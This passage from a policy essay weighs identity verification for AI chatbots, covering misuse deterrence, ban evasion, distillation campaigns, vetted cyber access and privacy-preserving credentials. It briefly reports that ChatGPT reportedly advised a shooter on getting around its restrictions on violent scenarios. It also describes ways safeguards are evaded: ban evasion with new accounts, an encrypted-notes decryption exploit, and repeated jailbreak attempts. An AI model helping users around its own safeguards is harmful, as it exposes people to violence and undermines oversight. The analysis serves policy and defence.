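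The researchers would need to count everyone they assigned to each group, including people who quit when asked for ID. Suppose 30 of every 100 people in the ID group quit, and they were the ones who most wanted to ask about abuse or immigration. The remaining 70 might behave just like the group that wasn't asked for ID, and a study of only those 70 would find no chilling effect.

Software could label the chats by topic and give researchers only the totals for each group, so that no employee had to read a conversation about, for example, an abortion. The labels should cover health, abuse, immigration and legal trouble, along with neutral subjects such as cooking. If verified users asked fewer questions on every topic, the likely cause would be the inconvenience of verification, but if they asked fewer about abuse and just as many about cooking, fear would be a better explanation. The study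 should run for at least six months, because Cho's results suggest that an early fall in participation may not last.

A large AI company has enough users to test whether identity verification makes people ask fewer sensitive questions. If 20% of unverified users asked a sensitive question in a given month, detecting a fall to 18% among verified users would take about 6,000 people per group, using the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size). For a rarer subject, such as domestic violence, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 people per group. University researchers would struggle to recruit that many, but ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

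Participants should know they are in a study and what happens to their data. But they might behave differently if the company told them it was looking for self-censorship, so it could describe the study as a test of sign-up methods and explain its full purpose afterwards. The company should also commit in advance to publishing the result, since a company that already requires ID has a reason to keep quiet about a large chilling effect.

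## Evidence that identity checks prevent misuse

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they check ID partly to prevent abuse, but neither has published a comparison of misuse before and after the checks began. Checks could deter misuse, stop banned users from coming back, limit how many accounts one person can open, help police find offenders, or let a company offer risky capabilities to professionals it has vetted. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, and some require a company to collect far more IDs than others.

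### Deterrence

Someone planning a fraud might hesitate to use a chatbot if the company had a copy of their passport. No published study has tested this on chatbot users, and identity rules in other industries have had modest results. South Korea's real-name law reduced the share of comments that were malicious by less than one percentage point in its first year. Mexico began requiring mobile phone customers to register their identity in 2009 and repealed the rule about three years later, after a review found that it had not helped to prevent or prosecute crime. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, often cites the Mexican case, but it is not a neutral source because its members profit from quick sign-ups.

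An identity check on a chatbot might deter people better than phone registration did, because a live selfie is harder to fake than a name on a form. But it can only deter them from using that chatbot. A fraudster might give up, write the scam emails himself, or switch to another model, and the company would see the same fall in misuse in each case.

### Keeping banned users out

Companies normally ban accounts rather than people, and opening another account may take only a new email address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI could report this only because it recognised the operation, so it is unclear how many banned users return unnoticed.

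The most serious known case is the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company banned it after a human review. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said she had got around the ban with a second account, despite systems designed to prevent this (CP24, 2026). OpenAI discovered that account only after police announced her name. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, writes that she used "various accounts", so there may have been others.

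If OpenAI had required ID from every user, she couldn't have opened a second account in her own name, but she might have borrowed a relative's document or used another company's chatbot. It is also unclear whether the second account had anything to do with the attack, though the chats that a court has ordered released on 8 December may clarify this. The case shows that a banned user can return to ChatGPT, but not that an ID check would have prevented the shooting.

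ChatGPT's own restrictions may have mattered more than an identity check. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its restrictions on violent scenarios. If that is right, knowing her name wouldn't have fixed the failure.

Enforcing bans by ID also takes more data than any other use of identity checks. It works only if the company checks every new user, because otherwise a banned person can open an unverified account. The company must also keep some trace of each banned user's ID for as long as the ban lasts. If it deleted everything after seven days, the banned person could then return. OpenAI must likewise keep some trace of each developer's ID to limit them to one verified account. Anthropic checks only some users, so it would probably notice a returning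 banned user only if the new account also attracted attention.

### Reporting users to the police

OpenAI considered telling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 but decided against it. Its rule at the time, as SeekYourSounds quotes it, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

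OpenAI has since loosened the rule and says it would refer the same account today. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families. He wants a national minimum standard for reporting because he doesn't trust AI companies to set their own.

OpenAI could have made this change without collecting IDs. It found the second account once it had the shooter's name, which suggests that she had given her real name or other details that matched. If so, a verified name would have added little to a referral, though it would matter much more for an account under a false name.

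A looser rule also sends police to more people who would not have hurt anyone. OpenAI cites the distress of an unexpected police visit as one reason to avoid over-enforcement. Suppose the company refers 1,000 accounts a year and ten belong to people who would otherwise commit violence. Verified names would help officers reach those ten quickly, but would also lead officers to visit the other 990.

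### Limiting accounts per person

The best evidence that companies need some limit on accounts comes from distillation, or training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often distill their own models, but they object when a competitor secretly uses thousands of accounts to do it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

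OpenAI's case involved many more accounts relative to the number of prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, and by 28 July it had counted 15,000 suspicious users, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of the campaign but published no evidence. It also said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected, so some of the 15,000 users may have had no connection to Moonshot.

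A cap on prompts per user would not have stopped people who sent four each, but a limit of one account per person might have. The organisers would then have needed thousands of people willing to show their faces, or thousands of stolen identities that could pass a selfie test. This is the strongest argument for identity checks in either company's reports.

How well identity checks would work depends on the price of a verified account. At an assumed black-market price of $50, replacing the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's case would have cost $1.2 million. That would put most spammers out of business, but a large AI company might well pay it. Breaches such as IDScan's add to the supply of stolen documents.

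Both companies tightened sign-up after these campaigns. Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls and fixed the bug the attackers had used. The model writes encrypted notes while it works through a task, and the attackers had copied these notes from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt them in another. The fix stopped this method from working for anyone, whether or not they had verified their identity.

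OpenAI had been asking some organisations for ID since April 2025, more than a year before this campaign. The most useful figure for judging these checks would be the number of the 15,000 suspicious users who had passed one. Thousands of passes would mean the checks are easy to beat, while very few would mean that they probably work and that OpenAI applied them too narrowly. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

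Companies can also detect distillation from how accounts behave. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns, some going back to at least late 2024 (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, reports that the agencies advised AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest. The agencies also warned that distillers hide their identity by going through cloud providers and resellers that scramble users' technical data. Verifying a reseller's identity doesn't tell an AI company who the reseller's customers are.

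The public benefit of stopping distillation is uncertain too. Anthropic warns that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against helping with weapons or cyberattacks, but Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a distillation campaign yields. The AI companies also have money at stake. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) cites the journalist Peter Hall's observation that their most obvious interest is in protecting their lead. The threat may still be real, but that interest is a reason to ask who benefits when ordinary users hand over their identity documents.

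### Tracing offenders

Between late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial companies (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). Shinhan Bank said the attack compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers. At least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local reports.

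The American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The hacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that connects to a language model and searches networks for weaknesses. He had left folders open on the internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the folders contained his ARTEX settings and the histories of his sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

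Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that chat logs helped identify the suspected hacker. He had asked Claude where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data. In another session, he had asked it to write him a CV as a security researcher, with his age, education, Telegram account and home city in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike concluded that he was probably a 26-year-old living there. A man who answered a call to a phone number in its report said he knew nothing about the matter.

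Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better, since the suspect "was hiding behind nothing at all". A register would probably have been no better for finding him. But if he had verified an account with his own passport, investigators would have had firmer grounds for naming him than a CV, which anyone can falsify.

Anthropic also traced offenders without identity checks. It linked some of the distillation accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the technical information sent with each prompt. It matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In the Maine case, investigators started from a prompt the suspect had shared.

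Identity checks may be more necessary than these successes suggest, because companies and police seldom announce cases in which they failed to find anyone. Careless offenders leave other clues, as the bank hacker did, and the most careful will use somebody else's document. Checks should help most with people in between, who disguise their email and IP address but would verify with their own passport. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such people there are.

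If police published how many of OpenAI's child-abuse reports they had to drop because they couldn't identify the account holder, that figure would be a fairly direct measure of how many investigations could have continued with a verified name. It would overstate the benefit somewhat, because some of those account holders would have avoided a service that asked for ID.

### Access for vetted professionals

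Identity checks can also give people more access. Anthropic's ordinary models block a lot of security work because a request to test whether a software flaw is exploitable looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. If the company can't tell them apart, it has to either help or refuse both.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that relaxes these blocks for approved users. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

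| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

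Individual applicants go through Anthropic's usual ID check, and organisations go through business verification. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Anthropic still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other kinds of attack at all tiers.

The riskier tiers require more than proof of identity. A company that tests other companies' security can qualify for Red Team Access by showing, for example, a recent credit for discovering a software flaw or a recognised testing accreditation. The identity check establishes that this record belongs to the applicant. Applicants must also promise security measures, such as replacing the keys that give software access to Claude at least every seven days, because a criminal who can't get approval may try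 to steal an approved user's access.

Everyone in Anthropic's cyber verification programme must by default let the company retain their data. In an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said it needed the data to monitor for misuse and detect bad actors. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can also use the programme with zero data retention. An independent researcher is unlikely to have an exemption, so Anthropic keeps her prompts about malware. She also gives her passport, and perhaps an image of her face, to the company that verifies identities for Anthropic.

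OpenAI launched a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists an August announcement about putting its cyber models "in more trusted hands" and a September one about "frontline defenders".

Anthropic says high demand has delayed its Red Team reviews, which is some evidence that professionals want this access. Evidence on safety is harder to find, since neither company has said how many applicants it turned away for trying to deceive it or how often approved users broke the rules. Even so, this use of identity checks seems the easiest to justify, because it involves few people, they choose to apply, and they get something in return. The main danger is that companies will move ordinary capabilities behind the same check. Governments might also want to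 decide who gets through, as the US government did with its June 2026 directive on foreign nationals.

### Getting around a check

A determined person can get around an identity check with a stolen document, an account someone else verified, or a reseller. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computer, where there is no account to verify or ban.

The bank hacker combined these routes easily. According to CrowdStrike's findings, which Bot Mutiny relays, ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model that he had probably reached through a reseller. In some of his sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool, he used models from Zhipu AI and xAI instead of Anthropic's. If Anthropic had demanded his passport, he would probably have continued with the other companies' models. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described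 a second group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages offer better evidence of how many people go elsewhere. In 2025 a team led by David Lang compared Google searches in American states that had passed such laws with those in states that hadn't. Within three months, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't rose by about 48%. Searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by about 24%.

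The two percentage changes start from different bases, so they don't mean that nearly everybody switched, and they measure searches rather than visits. The complying site, Pornhub, also blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages, so many of them couldn't show ID. Louisiana is a closer test of age checks themselves, because Pornhub introduced them there. Pornhub's owner said that traffic in the state fell by about 80%. The company opposes these laws, but its figure fits the general pattern.

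One chatbot is about as good as another for writing a scam email, so identity checks at one company should send users to its competitors, much as the pornography laws did. Checks should prevent more misuse when only a few companies' models can do the harmful task. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve, but the identity records companies collect in the meantime may last for years.

### What bank identity rules have achieved

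Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, mainly to stop criminals from hiding money. In 2020 the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that money-laundering controls worldwide affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than 100 times as much as the authorities recover. Europol, the EU's police agency, had earlier estimated that European authorities confiscate about 1.1% of criminal profits. Both percentages depend on guesses about how much money criminals make.

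These estimates probably undervalue identity checks. The amount of money confiscated is a poor measure of success because a bank record may help convict someone whose money is gone, and nobody can count the criminals deterred from opening an account. Much of the expense also comes from monitoring payments rather than checking passports.

Criminals can also get around bank rules by finding one firm that doesn't follow them. For their book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, although international rules called for it. Chatbot users don't need to find a company that breaks the rules, because most countries don't require chatbots to verify identity.

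### Checking everyone or only flagged users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 12,000 of them are dangerous. If the company checks everyone, it collects 100,000 IDs for each dangerous user:

1,200,000,000 ÷ 12,000 = 100,000

Now suppose that software flags 1.2 million accounts as suspicious, and that these include 9,600 of the dangerous users, or 80%. If the company checks only the flagged accounts, it collects 125 IDs for each dangerous user:

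1,200,000 ÷ 9,600 = 125

All of these figures are assumptions. The second result depends mostly on how often the software flags harmless users, which in the example is about one in 1,000. The table varies that rate but keeps the number of dangerous users caught at 9,600.

| Harmless users flagged | IDs collected | IDs per dangerous user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 130,000 | 13.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 125 |
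| 1% | 12 million | 1,250 |
| 10% | 120 million | 12,500 |
| Everyone checked | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |

Even software that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless users would need only an eighth as many IDs per dangerous user identified as a universal check. It would lose this advantage only if it flagged 80% of harmless users, the same share as it flags of dangerous users, because it would then be no better than picking accounts at random.

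Checking everyone would also cover the 2,400 dangerous users the software missed, but the company would have to collect almost 1.2 billion more IDs, or about 500,000 for each of those users. The calculation assumes that dangerous users show their own documents. If nine in ten used false ones or went elsewhere, each figure in the last column would be ten times as high.

Targeted checks attach a verified name to a conversation that software marked as suspicious, and about 1.19 million of the 1.2 million people checked in the example are harmless. Leaking such a record would harm a person more than leaking proof that they use a chatbot, but it would have to be 800 times as harmful (100,000 ÷ 125) to cancel out the advantage of targeted checks.

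The company could also restrict the flagged accounts without asking for ID. A passport would help it enforce a ban against the user later or give police a name, but it doesn't show whether a suspicious chat was innocent. A user who wants to explain that she was writing a crime novel needs someone to read the chat.

False flags also add up over time. If the software wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of harmless users each month, about 5.8% of them would have to show ID within five years (1 − 0.999^60), or roughly 70 million people. The number would be lower if the software kept flagging the same people, such as novelists and nurses. A company that says it checks only a small share of its users should therefore publish how many it has checked in total, and how many of those turned out to have done nothing wrong.

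## Systems that check identity without linking it to conversations

A company can check who its users are without being able to look up their conversations by name. It can delete the ID, let a third party hold it, stop storing chats, or use cryptography that proves a person passed a check without revealing which person. Each method makes it harder to link identities to chats, but most also weaken some defence against misuse.

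### Keeping only a yes or no

The simplest design is to delete the ID and selfie right after the check and record only that the user passed, as Yoti does for Claude's age checks. If Ana's passport went through such a system, a thief who broke in a year later would not find it, and a subpoena would produce her email address and a record that she passed. This design helps most against breaches. It also makes surveillance and coercion harder, though her payment card may still identify her. She may still censor herself, because she has only the company's word that it deleted anything.

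The company can also no longer recognise the user, so it can't enforce a ban. One person could verify a thousand accounts, and police tracing an offender would get no name.

One compromise is to store a hash of the document number, a scrambled version that is always the same for the same number. The company can then recognize a passport it has seen before. A thief who steals the hashes can't reverse the calculation, but can hash all billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for a match, which takes a single graphics card about a second. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this unless the thief also steals the key. Even with a key, a court could give the company a suspect's passport number and order it to look for a match.

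### Separate holders with no shared identifier

Persona holds Ana's passport photo and Anthropic holds her chats, but a shared reference connects the two. Persona could instead give Ana a signed digital token as proof that she passed the identity check, and she could give it to Anthropic herself. Even a thief who broke into both companies would then find no account number that appeared in both sets of files.

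Persona could limit each person to one token per chatbot. Requiring a token for every account would then limit people to one account and keep most banned users out. However, Anthropic could no longer open Ana's document when she appealed a decision. Police with a chat log also couldn't get her name from Anthropic alone.

Someone might still be able to match the two sets of files by timing. If Persona issues ten tokens a minute and Ana uses hers straight away, the timing narrows the candidates to about ten people, and the location of her IP address may single her out. She could wait a day to avoid a timing match, but Persona can also keep a copy of every token it signs, so the files could be matched by the token itself. A government that could compel both companies to hand over their files would be able to link her name to her chats.

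### Zero data retention

A company can also verify users' identities but keep none of their conversations, a policy called zero data retention. A verified name then leads to an account with no chat logs, so there is little to seize, steal or use for blackmail. Users who trust the company to do this also have less reason to censor themselves.

Ordinary consumers can't get it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and OpenAI offers it only to API customers it has approved. Even for those who qualify, there are exceptions:

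- If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers.
- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, so that a person can review them. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.
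- Some features, such as stored files and batch jobs, keep data whatever the customer has arranged.

These systems make it harder to detect attacks spread over many requests. Suppose each variation of a forbidden prompt has a 1 in 200 chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is about 92% (1 − 0.995^500). A provider that keeps its classifier results could still notice hundreds of refusals on one account, but it would struggle to detect an attacker who used many accounts or split the job into steps that each looked harmless.

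### Looking for misuse in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is meant to avoid that trade-off by moving the chat logs instead of deleting them. Anthropic announced it in September 2026, three months after it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had found that rule hard to accept.

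EFS has launched, though only as a public beta. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, lists it as available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. For a bank, it works like this:

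1. The bank stores its prompts and Claude's replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs that someone has stolen an employee's login.
3. If they find one, they create an alert, called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The bank's own security staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

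OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing. Early customers were testing it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI now lists it among its API data controls.

| Arrangement | Where the chats are | Software compares many requests | Who normally reviews a flagged chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Yes | A small group of approved reviewers |
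| Anthropic's older zero data retention | Not stored, unless flagged | No | Nobody, unless Anthropic kept it |
| EFS | The customer's cloud | Yes | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Yes | The customer's staff |

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen login, or an AI agent exceeding its instructions. If the customer itself is the attacker, the alert goes to the attacker. Under the approach described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also receives the type and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. It is less clear how much Anthropic learns from a Safety Case, but Anthropic restricts EFS to eligible organisations, so an outright criminal customer is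 less likely.

These systems protect the employer better than the employee. If a bank clerk uses Claude at work to ask about her depression, her employer's cloud stores the chat, probably under a login with her real name. Someone who steals data from Anthropic won't find the chat, but her employer's security team could.

Neither system would transfer easily to consumers. A bank has a contract with Anthropic and a reputation to protect, but a fraudster with a personal account could delete his logs. OpenAI also has a version that keeps encrypted chats on its own servers and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. That would suit individuals better, but it too is for API customers, and the legal exception means a court order could still expose the chats.

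### Signing something without seeing it

In all of these designs, users have to trust companies to delete records or not to compare them. Anonymous credentials require much less trust. They rely on techniques such as the blind signature, which the American cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. He compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the document inside, which the signer never sees.

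In this example with tiny numbers, an issuer checks Ana's passport and agrees to give her one signature. The issuer has published two numbers, n = 33 and e = 3, and kept a third, d = 7, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by 33, written "mod 33". The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it to get the original number back.

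1. Ana chooses a message, 4, and a secret blinding factor, 2. In a real system, the message would be a long random serial number.
2. She sends the issuer 4 × 2³ mod 33 = 32.
3. The issuer signs it and returns 32⁷ mod 33, which also happens to be 32.
4. Ana removes the blinding factor by multiplying by 17, the inverse of 2 (2 × 17 = 34, which leaves 1). She gets 32 × 17 mod 33 = 16.
5. She shows a chatbot company the message 4 and the signature 16. The company checks that 16³ mod 33 = 4.

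This works because raising to the 7th power reverses cubing. The issuer computed (4 × 2³)⁷, which is 4⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2. So the issuer returned twice the signature on 4, and Ana divided by 2 to recover the signature.

The issuer never saw 4 and can't work it out from 32. A message of 5 with a blinding factor of 7 would also have produced 32 (5 × 7³ = 1,715, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33). Any other message that shares no factor with 33 would too, given the right blinding factor. Even if the issuer and the chatbot company pooled all their records, they couldn't tell from the numbers which customer had received the signature on 4.

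Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use the factors to work out d, so real systems use an n with more than 600 digits. Someone who factored such an n could forge new credentials but still couldn't trace the old ones.

The issuer can't see what it is signing, so it needs a separate key for each fact, such as one for "over 18" and another for "verified person". It must also use the same keys for everybody, because a signature made with a key unique to Ana would identify her.

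Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, use blind signatures to confirm that a request is authorised without identifying the user who sent it.

Blind signatures greatly reduce surveillance and coercion through identity records, because nobody holds a record connecting a user's name to their account. A breach of the chatbot company exposes no names, although the issuer may still hold copies of passports that could be stolen. The tradeoff is that the company can't tell the police who a user is. If each person can get only one signature, the company can limit accounts, but a signature that works only once gives it no lasting way to recognise someone.

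### Banning people without naming them

To enforce a ban, a company needs to recognise a returning user but doesn't need to know her name. More advanced anonymous credentials give each user a fixed pseudonym at each service.

Suppose Ana's phone holds a secret number, 6, which the issuer has signed without seeing. Each service has its own public base number. Her phone raises the base to the power 6 and takes the remainder after dividing by 23:

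- Service A has base 2, and 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18.
- Service B has base 3, and 3⁶ = 729, which leaves 16.

Service A will always know Ana as 18. If it bans 18, she can't pick another number, because her phone must also send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer signed without revealing the secret. Service B knows her as 16, and the two services can't tell that 18 and 16 are the same person. They could try every possible secret with numbers this small, but real secrets have dozens of digits.

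In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft, propose using this kind of pseudonym to show that an online account belongs to a real person and not an AI. Their proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody can trace how people use them, even if issuers and services collude. An issuer could be a government or a private organisation, and it needn't use biometrics.

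Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls who can get online, but this lets one person hold several credentials, one from each. If Anthropic had accepted credentials from five issuers, the distillers who used 24,000 accounts would have needed at least 4,800 real people. That is a serious obstacle, but people might sell their access. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify an account and then hand it over to a bot. They propose that credentials expire or that holders verify themselves again from time to time.

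Lost phones are a harder problem. If Ana loses hers, the issuer can give her a credential with a new secret, but she will then have new pseudonyms and can escape any ban. If the issuer keeps a copy of her secret so that it can restore her old credential, it can also calculate her pseudonym at every service. Limiting replacements to one a year would still let each banned person start over up to once a year. That is probably good enough for spam, but not for someone who has threatened to shoot people.

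The pseudonyms also stop companies from warning each other. If OpenAI banned 18, it couldn't tell Anthropic to look out for 16.

### Naming someone under a court order

Under a pseudonym system, police see a number instead of a name, but cryptography can let them recover the name in exceptional cases. When Ana opens her account, her phone encrypts her legal name and sends it to the chatbot company, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches the one on her credential. The company stores the encrypted name but can't read it. Several independent parties hold pieces of the key and agree to use them only if a judge orders it.

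A straight line illustrates how to split a key. Suppose the key is 5, which is the height of the line y = 5 + 3x at x = 0. One party gets the height at x = 1, which is 8, another gets 11 (at x = 2), and a third gets 14 (at x = 3). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. A party with only one height learns nothing useful, because a line through that point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems do this with remainders, and each party can do its part of the decryption separately, so the whole key never exists in one place.

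The right number of parties depends on whom the user fears. Suppose five parties hold pieces of the decryption key and any three can decrypt. If each had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least three being corrupt would be just under 1%. But the chances aren't independent if one government can compel all five, so some of them should be in other countries. That would slow decryption, because in an emergency three people on different continents would have to respond the same night.

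The United States tried something similar in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, for investigators to use when they had legal authority. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, which also ran the investigations. The plan failed after strong opposition.

Conditional naming gives criminal investigators most of the benefit of verified identity, and a thief who steals the account database gets only encrypted names. It is also stricter than current US rules on subpoenas for names. But it brings back some of the chilling effect, because users know that someone can identify them.

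### The EU's age app and identity wallet

The European Union is building the largest public systems of this kind. In July 2025 the European Commission released a design for an age-verification app, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain signed up to test it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in April 2026 that the app was technically ready.

A user proves her age to an issuer once, for example with a national electronic ID. The issuer then loads a batch of single-use proofs onto her phone. Each website she visits gets a different proof, which shows only that she is old enough, so two websites can't recognise her as the same visitor. The first version used ordinary signatures instead of blind ones, so an issuer that kept copies of its proofs could identify her if a website handed over the one it had received. The Commission planned to fix this later with zero-knowledge proofs.

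The app would replace the passport scan for a chatbot company that only has to keep children out. It would not help the company enforce bans or limit accounts, because its proofs are designed so that websites cannot use them to recognise anyone.

A 2024 EU law requires every member state to offer its residents at least one European Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that can hold a national ID, a driving licence or a diploma, and the user chooses which details to share. Under the law, using the wallet is voluntary, and people can use pseudonyms where a service has no legal need for their name.

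The wallet's privacy depends on its cryptography. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design couldn't provide the untraceability the law calls for, because it relied on conventional signatures that act like serial numbers. They recommended anonymous credentials instead. A chatbot company could also use the wallet to ask for a full legal name, which would be more convenient than a passport scan but would link the user's identity to their chats in the same way.

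### Chats that the company cannot read

The strongest protection for the chats themselves is to process them where the AI company can't see them. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's operator can't normally read. Before sending a prompt, the user's phone gets a signed statement from the processor identifying the program it is running, a step called remote attestation. The phone sends the prompt only if it recognises the program.

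Pham and colleagues list Apple, Google and Meta among the companies using such hardware for AI. They also describe methods that keep the prompt encrypted even during the calculation, so users don't have to trust the hardware. They judge these methods too slow and expensive for normal use.

If the sealed program keeps no logs, police and thieves have nothing to collect afterwards. The AI company gives up human review, so it must rely on automatic checks inside the sealed area. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. If software wrongly blocks a novelist, for example, nobody at the company can read her chat to correct the mistake unless she sends it to them.

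The hardware can also be breached. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from sealed areas on current server processors. They needed physical access to the machine, which most thieves wouldn't have but the company that owns the data centre would.

### What the cryptography leaves open

Adler and colleagues note that a government that issues credentials may also be able to force services to hand over their records, so the system has to stay private even then. Blind signatures can keep past activity private in that case. But a government could still compel an issuer to refuse or revoke the credential of someone it dislikes, and if every chatbot required a credential, that person would lose access to all of them. A government could also order the makers of a wallet app to copy users' secrets in the next update, though publishing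 the app's code would make this easier to detect.

Identity checks would unintentionally exclude some people. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have documents but no suitable phone, or share a phone with a relative. Accepting credentials from several kinds of issuer and offering in-person checks at post offices or libraries would help.

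Anonymous credentials also don't hide what people type, and experiments have shown that the text alone sometimes identifies its author. A fixed pseudonym makes identification easier because it links everything one person has written. Pham and colleagues could group chats by author considerably better than chance, even without accounts. Ana would therefore be safest if she used an anonymous credential and the company didn't store her chats.

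Better cryptography may not reduce self-censorship, because few users can tell whether a system uses blind signatures to keep their identity separate from their chats or merely promises to keep them separate. A nurse who closes the chat window because she once showed her driving licence may do the same after confirming her identity in a government app.

Companies have also been slow to adopt these systems. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) reports that decentralised credentials, which don't depend on one central authority, are little used. The paper proposes having a language model inside a trusted system read a person's existing records, such as emails or bank data, and issue a credential about that person. In principle, a security researcher could then prove her experience to an AI company without giving her name. But applicants might doctor their records to fool the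 model.

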